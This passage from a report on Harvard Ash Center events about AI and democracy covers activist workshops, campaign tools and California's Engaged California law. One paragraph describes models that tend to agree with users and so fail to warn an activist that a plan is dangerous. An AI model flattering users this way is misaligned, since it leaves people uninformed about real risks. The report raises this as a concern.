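All of these figures come from people selling the products, and Guterman cites no outside test of them. None shows that a campaign won more votes or that a council passed better laws.

Schneier asked whether the tools make politics more democratic or increase existing differences in power. Berger acknowledged that DonorAtlas does most for people who are already good at fundraising. "We make the best better," he said. Lin had a stronger claim to be reducing those differences, because small local governments often lack the staff to research legislation, though faster drafting helps officials first.

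The panelists also differed on values. DonorAtlas calls itself nonpartisan but refuses clients who oppose reproductive rights or want looser gun laws. Quiller works with Democratic candidates and like-minded organizations. Lin called AI "only a tool" and argued that adjusting a model to remove bias is itself a bias. He preferred to add more data and more recent laws. Schneier replied that people might want an AI biased toward fairness or accuracy, so they should judge it by whether it has the biases they want. His answer is more useful than Lin's, because a drafting tool that learns from existing laws will tend to repeat the choices of past lawmakers. But it doesn't settle whose wishes should count when a council and its residents disagree.

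Lehr said a human must review the output before any AI contacts voters directly, "especially in these early years". Some campaigns have since moved toward direct contact. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns are experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Lehr later wrote the Ash Center's field report on AI in the midterms. She had run a company in the market she was describing, which gave her unusual knowledge of the subject but may also have influenced her account.

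Schneier and Sanders made a broader case for reform in their talk on *Rewiring Democracy* on 23 October 2025, which Allen moderated. Their main argument, according to Schneier on Security's *News Tagged "Harvard Ash Center"* (2025), is that computers, the internet and AI keep reshaping society but many democratic institutions haven't adapted, so citizens and civic technologists should help remake them. In the Campaign Trend Podcast's *Bruce Schneier on AI as Democracy's Power Magnifier*, Schneier says AI can either spread power or concentrate it, and that deepfakes are not the biggest concern.

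### What activists proposed in 2024

Simon and Altay's reassuring findings apply to broadly democratic countries. Under an authoritarian government, activists also have to worry about AI surveillance and arrest. At a Nonviolent Action Lab meeting at the Ash Center on 13 December 2024, 19 activists, social scientists and technologists discussed what activists could do. In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth (2025) argued that movements had been slow to adopt AI and that the gap between them and their opponents could widen.

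Participants began by listing the problems movements face, and an AI tool sorted these into five groups. They then heard a presentation on current AI, discussed possible uses in small groups, and attended three panels on existing practice, research and ethics. In the final session they agreed on priorities. Attendees took turns making notes, and the organizers used PingPong, an AI tool developed at Harvard Kennedy School, to summarize the proceedings as a reference for the report. Outsiders can't check how well AI sorted the problems or summarized the proceedings.

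| Challenge | Proposed uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Repression and threats | Track police responses to protests; identify likely infiltrators; monitor activists' stress |
| Gaps in organization and leadership | Suggest strategies from historical cases; help mediate disputes; support online assemblies and training |
| Misinformation and media control | Detect bots and deepfakes; tailor messages; run small models without the internet |
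| Limited technology and resources | Produce campaign material quickly; share tools and advice among organizers |
| Poor understanding of adversaries | Rehearse opponents' responses; map the institutions that support a regime |

In the best example, a real case from Russia, activists used AI to examine a huge archive of polling-station video after the 2018 presidential election. An algorithm counted people as they entered, voted and left, and flagged unusual movements near the ballot boxes. The activists identified likely cases of ballot stuffing. According to the participant who described the project, the government then stopped releasing election footage. AI did work that volunteers could hardly have done by hand, but the method depended on data that the government could withdraw.

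Some of the other proposals carry obvious risks. A system that predicts infiltrators will sometimes accuse loyal members, and that suspicion can break up a group even without police interference. Records of activists' stress levels would be valuable to an interrogator. Participants themselves worried that companies would store movements' plans on their platforms, and that AI would help governments combine surveillance data. They also discussed censorship. Russian-language material about the war in Ukraine differs in tone and vocabulary from Ukrainian-language material, so a model may give biased answers that users notice only if they compare answers across languages.

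Participants settled on four priorities:

1. A consortium to connect AI developers with democracy movements.
2. Early and systematic training for activists.
3. Research that uses AI and also evaluates its effects on movements.
4. A code of conduct.

Three months later, Chenoweth reported in *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop* that several organizations had begun to offer training. CANVAS, which trains nonviolent activists, had launched an initiative called Activist Intelligence. Chenoweth suggested that slow adoption had less to do with disliking algorithms than with not knowing what the tools could do.

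### What changed by December 2025

The second workshop had 24 participants, ten of whom had attended the first, and included more technologists and practitioners. Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026) wrote in *AI for Democracy Movements* that some of what participants had believed a year earlier was already out of date. AI agents could now carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, and activists were experimenting widely with AI. In Belarus, the opposition had used a chatbot as a fake candidate to protest limits on who could run. In Venezuela, AI newscasters had reported on repression during the government's 2024 crackdown.

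Participants broadly agreed that movements should engage with AI now, that humans should remain responsible for strategy and values, and that activists needed a shared statement of ethical principles. The second point was more cautious than much of the 2024 discussion, when some participants had hoped AI could transform how movements form strategy. Chenoweth and colleagues now warned activists against using AI agents to write strategy documents quickly, because a model may lack local knowledge and reduce a complex campaign to a few bullet points. They still considered AI useful for training and for rehearsing an opponent's possible responses.

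The organizers also set up three working groups to pursue the four priorities. One is drafting separate codes of conduct for users, funders and developers, with a first draft due in summer 2026. Another is reviewing the research and planning an evaluation of promising tools. The third covers both the proposed links with technologists and basic training for activists.

### The case for adoption and the objections to it

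Chenoweth and colleagues' main argument for adopting AI is that movements that refuse it will fall further behind authoritarian governments, anti-democratic groups and large corporations, which already use it for surveillance, persuasion and organizing. This is a good reason to study what opponents do with AI but a weaker reason to copy them, because a government with police and access to phone records can exploit surveillance in ways a movement can't. Slow adoption of generative AI also can't explain the start of movements' recent run of defeats, which the Nonviolent Action Lab dates to 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT.

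The other argument for adoption is that AI can give organizers more time to meet people by summarizing canvassing notes, cleaning data, translating, and drafting routine messages. The objection is that new activists may learn to organize by doing these tasks, so a movement that hands them to AI may save time this year but have fewer experienced organizers later.

Participants disagreed about whether AI would strengthen or weaken personal ties more generally. Some feared a repeat of social media, which let activists reach millions of strangers but may have drawn effort away from local, in-person organizing. Others had used chatbots for outreach and were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine. They suspected that people liked feeling heard. This is encouraging, but chatting with a bot takes much less commitment than joining a risky protest,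 and Chenoweth and colleagues think the effect may fade as such messages become common.

Participants worried that models have too much Western material in their training data, produce made-up facts, and tend to agree with the user. Such biases matter more when the stakes are high. For example, an activist planning a march under a dictatorship needs to know that the plan is dangerous, but may not learn this from a model that tends to agree with its users.

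Surveillance is the hardest objection to answer, because the most capable tools usually run on company servers. Participants wanted movements to own or control their AI infrastructure as far as possible, and wanted designers to assume that someone is watching. Many groups lack the money and technical staff to do this. Internet shutdowns, local needs and levels of trust also vary so much between countries that participants rejected any general rule for adoption. They disagreed about whether movements should experiment freely or develop tools more deliberately. Free experimentation is faster, but groups repeat one another's mistakes and rarely check whether a tool worked.

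Both workshop reports record opinions and contain no measurements of AI's effects on a movement's size, discipline, safety or chances of success. The research group planned its first rigorous evaluation for fall and winter 2026. To settle the main dispute, the evaluators would need to compare similar groups with and without a tool, and find out whether people in each kept turning up, trusted one another and stayed safe. Counting messages sent or hours saved would not be enough.

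## How recordings and summaries were used outside Harvard

People outside Harvard could use an Ash Center recording or summary in four ways, each requiring different evidence. Another website may republish the material, which anyone can confirm by comparing the texts. An outside writer may cite it to support an argument. Speakers may reuse it in their later talks and essays. Officials may change a policy because of it, but showing this requires a document or witness connecting the decision to the event. Similar ideas and shared authors don't prove influence, because many people who work on AI and democracy know one another and draw on the same examples.

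In most known cases, the recordings and summaries were republished or reused by speakers. The most detailed citation comes from a hostile critic. California's law on public deliberation is the most likely case of the center's events influencing policy, but it has no documented link to them.

### Reposts and catalog entries

The first 2024 elections webinar circulated mainly among organizations that already had a connection to it. The MIT Media Lab, whose Connection Science group co-hosted the webinar, reposted the opening of the Ash Center's article. The Boston Global Forum, a think tank with Pentland on its board, posted only the passage on his proposal for verified but anonymous users, omitting Persily's warning about AI panic and Allen's electoral reforms. Neither site added any comment.

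Two catalogs list Chenoweth's report on the Nonviolent Action Lab's first workshop. The Civic Tech Field Guide added it on 14 March 2025, and the Social Science Research Council, a US research nonprofit, has an entry that reproduces most of Chenoweth's introduction. These entries make the report easier to find but don't assess it. Vulners, a database of software vulnerabilities, has a copy of Schneier's announcement of the IWORD essays, but this is even weaker evidence of use. The database probably copied the announcement because Schneier's blog is mostly about security.

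### Podcasts and essays

The Allen Lab released recordings of its May 2024 conference on the Ash Center's *Conference on the Political Economy of AI Podcast Episodes* page and published an accompanying collection of essays. In one essay, according to the Ash Center, Hubbard explores forms of ownership and governance, including cooperatives, that might make AI serve the public better. In another, Ajeet Singh argues that health care companies often use AI to increase revenue at the expense of patients' health. His example is Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health program for older people. He applies the conference's general criticism of capital to an industry where researchers could check it against patient outcomes.

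Schneier (2024), in *Essays from the Second IWORD*, announced on 8 March that the Ash Center had posted twelve essays from IWORD 2023. The comments under his post are a rare sign of an outside audience. One commenter had sampled four essays and could endorse none of them, while another thought Jon Evans's *Experimentocracy* was worth a quick read.

Aviv Ovadya, founder of the AI & Democracy Foundation, adapted his essay from his talk at the workshop. Ovadya (2024), in *Democracy as Approximation*, argues that every real democracy is an imperfect version of an ideal that nobody can reach. One reason is that people disagree about the ideal. Some want everyone affected by a decision to have an equal voice, while others want the people most affected to have a greater one. The other reason is that people have limited time and money. Ovadya compares four kinds of democracy by how they use people's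 attention:

| Method | Whose attention it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Election | A little from every voter, a lot from a few representatives | Money and incumbency help candidates win voters' attention |
| Referendum | A little from every voter on each decision | Money can also sway voters' attention |
| Participatory process | A medium amount from people who care most and have time | Most people stay on the sidelines |
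| Citizens' assembly | A lot from a small sample chosen by lottery | Most people never get a place |

Ovadya thinks AI could ease the limits on people's attention through a technique called elicitation inference. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a proposal. Nobody will read all of them, so each person votes on 20, which takes a few minutes. A machine-learning system then predicts how each person would have voted on the other 980. The organizers get an estimate of everyone's opinion of every proposal, but 98% of the votes are predictions. If the system predicts badly for people who write in an unusual dialect, the result will misrepresent them even though they took part. Ovadya acknowledges the danger of bias but compares it with the usual alternative, in which whoever sets the agenda decides what people can vote on.

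He also recommends combining methods to offset their weaknesses. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, for example, a small sample of residents studies a ballot question closely and summarizes the arguments on both sides. The state sends the summary to all voters so they can benefit from that work before voting.

The essay is a clear case of a speaker reusing a talk, but its main idea predates the workshop. Two months earlier, Ovadya's *Reimagining Democracy for AI* had called for investment in representative deliberation and in AI tools to support it.

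### From the 2024 workshop to a keynote

Of these events, the Nonviolent Action Lab's December 2024 workshop has the best-documented later use. Chenoweth's report came out in February 2025. On 11 April Chenoweth drew on the workshop in a keynote at a conference held by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University. Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy, posted a transcript on 24 April.

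Chenoweth knew very little about AI, they told the audience, and students had pushed them into the subject. When a student asked about AI and movements for what felt like the 150th time, Chenoweth jokingly suggested asking ChatGPT. A research assistant did so, and the long answer started the discussions that led to the workshop.

The keynote explained more fully than the workshop report why movements have been losing. Over the past 125 years, nonviolent campaigns to remove a government or win independence succeeded about twice as often as armed ones, though success rates for both have fallen sharply. According to Chenoweth, nonviolent campaigns succeed when they attract people from all parts of society, win over the people the ruler depends on, make repression backfire, and vary their tactics. In Serbia in 2000, for example, police pretended not to hear an order to fire on protesters.

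Rulers have learned to counter these methods by buying off or purging officials who might defect, dominating the news, jailing selected activists instead of attacking crowds, and stirring up divisions. Myanmar's military government cut off the internet to stop protesters from organizing on Facebook, then restored it when it wanted news of an atrocity to spread. Besides the uses of AI the workshop had already discussed, Chenoweth suggested that it could help movements prepare legal documents that put abuses on the public record.

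Chenoweth also raised a problem that was not in the workshop report. A strategy tool would learn mostly from campaigns of the past 125 years, and what worked 60 years ago may not work against governments that have studied those campaigns. More historical data would not solve this problem, so it is a serious objection to AI coaching.

In the keynote, Chenoweth also misidentified the election in the workshop report's example of activists searching Russian polling-station video for ballot stuffing. Chenoweth said it happened during municipal elections, but it was the 2018 presidential election. Chenoweth also did not mention that the government later stopped releasing such footage, which made the method sound more repeatable than it was. The workshop report is the better source to cite for this case.

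Near the end, Chenoweth asked whether anyone in the audience knew of a code of conduct for activists' use of AI, and invited them to help create one if none existed. The second workshop, in December 2025, set up a group to write one. Chenoweth and colleagues thank the MacArthur Foundation for supporting that workshop, whereas the Ash Center and the Belfer Center had supported the first. The grant shows that an outside funder wanted the work to continue, but the first report may not have been the reason. The lab planned to bring the working groups together again in fall 2026.

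Other organizations were doing similar work. CANVAS's *Closing the Gap* (2025) appeared in the same month as Chenoweth's report and also called for training and resources to help activists catch up with autocrats. In the postscript to the workshop, Chenoweth did not claim credit for the training that CANVAS and others had begun to offer. Chenoweth also listed a series of hackathons that Cooperative Impact Lab held in summer 2024, months before the workshop.

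### A hostile reading

Natalie Winters, a conservative commentator, quotes the workshop report at length in her Substack article *Democrats Have Been Quietly War-Gaming AI for ‘Tactical’ Protests* (6 February 2026). She presents the workshop as a plan to "weaponize AI for protest movements" and warns that it could lead to permanent, AI-driven political mobilization in the United States.

Winters's quotations are largely accurate, and some are uncomfortable for the organizers. According to Chenoweth's report, participants suggested using AI to track allies and adversaries in real time. They also saw potential for movements to use techniques like those of hostile bots to infiltrate regimes or drain their resources. Winters points out that activists usually condemn such tactics when governments use them. The report records no objection to the idea, although it has a separate section on ethics.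 Discussion at the second workshop was more critical of activists. Chenoweth and colleagues asked whether activists should make deepfakes of opponents or flood legislators with AI-generated messages, and warned that they too can use AI recklessly.

Winters's interpretation is much weaker than her quotations. She writes that the report "endorses" AI that predicts who is an infiltrator, but the report attributes the idea to some participants and leaves it out of its four final priorities. Chenoweth did make a milder claim in the keynote, that most movements would benefit from tools that detect unusual activity and warn of security threats.

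The report also gives little support for the military comparison. It mentions military uses of AI as offering lessons in sticking to plans under pressure and training with virtual reality. Winters joins this to an earlier sentence about teaching nonviolent resistance, using an ellipsis to skip a paragraph break and passages on morale and wearable devices. She also says monitoring activists' stress is meant to "sustain long-term unrest", where the report refers to motivation and mental health. She leaves out the report's concerns about surveillance, biased data and unequal access to AI, and describes the code of conduct as a way to "normalize" AI in protests. In the report, the code is meant to set ethical limits, including that AI should assist activists and not replace them.

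The headline's claim about Democrats is the hardest to support. The workshop report names no political party as an organizer or funder, and Chenoweth described the activists who attended as coming from around the world. Winters could have mentioned that one participant, Hillary Lehr, had run Quiller, which works with Democratic candidates, but that would show a partisan connection for only one of 19 people and wouldn't show that Democrats ran the event.

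Winters is right that the ideas could apply in the United States, since the report does not limit them to dictatorships and Chenoweth spoke in the keynote about threats to American democracy. But the fact that activists could use a tool at home does not show that a party is directing them. Someone who cross-posted her article went further and called protests in Minneapolis "a military operation", which Winters did not write and nothing in the workshop report supports.

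### Looking for an effect on policy

In an article for Tech Policy Press, Alex Pascal, a senior fellow at the Allen Lab, and Nathan Sanders argue that US states are well placed to develop public AI. Sanders had already discussed public AI at the May 2024 conference. Pascal also wrote a paper with the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman on the national security case for public AI. The Ash Center lists both works, but its descriptions don't name any government that acted on them.

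The David & Lucile Packard Foundation, a private grant-maker, published a report on the emerging field of AI and democracy. The Ash Center says the Allen Lab contributed, but doesn't say how the lab contributed or whether it drew on its events. The report could influence which projects receive grants, but that would not be a change in government policy.

California has gone further than any of these proposals with Engaged California, a program that invites residents to discuss a problem, partly online, and recommend what the state should do. *California to launch first-in-the-nation digital democracy effort to improve public engagement* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes the program as modeled on Taiwan's and quotes Tang on working "with the people, not just for the people". Tang had used almost the same words at Harvard five months earlier.

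The Harvard forum is unlikely to have inspired the program, because work on the tool must have begun well before Tang spoke at Harvard in September 2024. Nathan Gardels of the Berggruen Institute, one of California's partners, said in the same announcement that the state had been developing the tool for two years. Tang could also advise California without the Ash Center's help. A columnist on democracy.community who had seen some of the early responses wrote that the program wouldn't be happening without Governor Gavin Newsom's support.

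California's list of partners includes Harvard's "Center for Internet and Society", presumably the Berkman Klein Center, but not the Ash Center. Ovadya was an affiliate of Berkman Klein when he wrote his IWORD essay, but that doesn't show that the essay or the workshop influenced the state.

Engaged California's first pilot asked people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires about recovery and led to 19 recommendations. In the second, more than 1,450 state employees offered over 2,500 ideas for making government work better. These figures show that people took part, but not how many of their ideas the state adopted. On 7 May 2026, the Office of the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* that the third round would ask all Californians how AI was affecting their work and what the state should do about it. A smaller group,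 chosen to reflect the workforce, would then discuss the proposals in live forums.

A bill by Assemblymember Irwin made the program permanent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2103* (2026) explains that the program had existed only under administrative authority, so a future governor could have ended it. The committee also worried that the bill would let one official choose the topics and would take the program's funding out of the annual budget process. The bill's listed supporters include Project Liberty, whose institute was already a program partner, and the technology industry group TechNet. Neither the analysis nor the governor's two announcements mention the Ash Center or its events. An idea from Harvard could still have reached Sacramento through a private conversation or oral testimony that these documents don't record.

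The December 2025 InnovateUS workshop with Tang used California as an example, and the Ash Center published a commentary on the bill after it became law. Neither of these documented links shows California using the center's recordings or summaries.

According to CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), the bill became law on 19 September 2026 and establishes the program from 1 January 2027. Outside organizations that help fund the program may not choose topics or join the deliberations. The state must report each year who requested each topic, whether it carried out earlier recommendations, and whether those recommendations eased the problem. Those reports should be better evidence of the program's effects than participant numbers.
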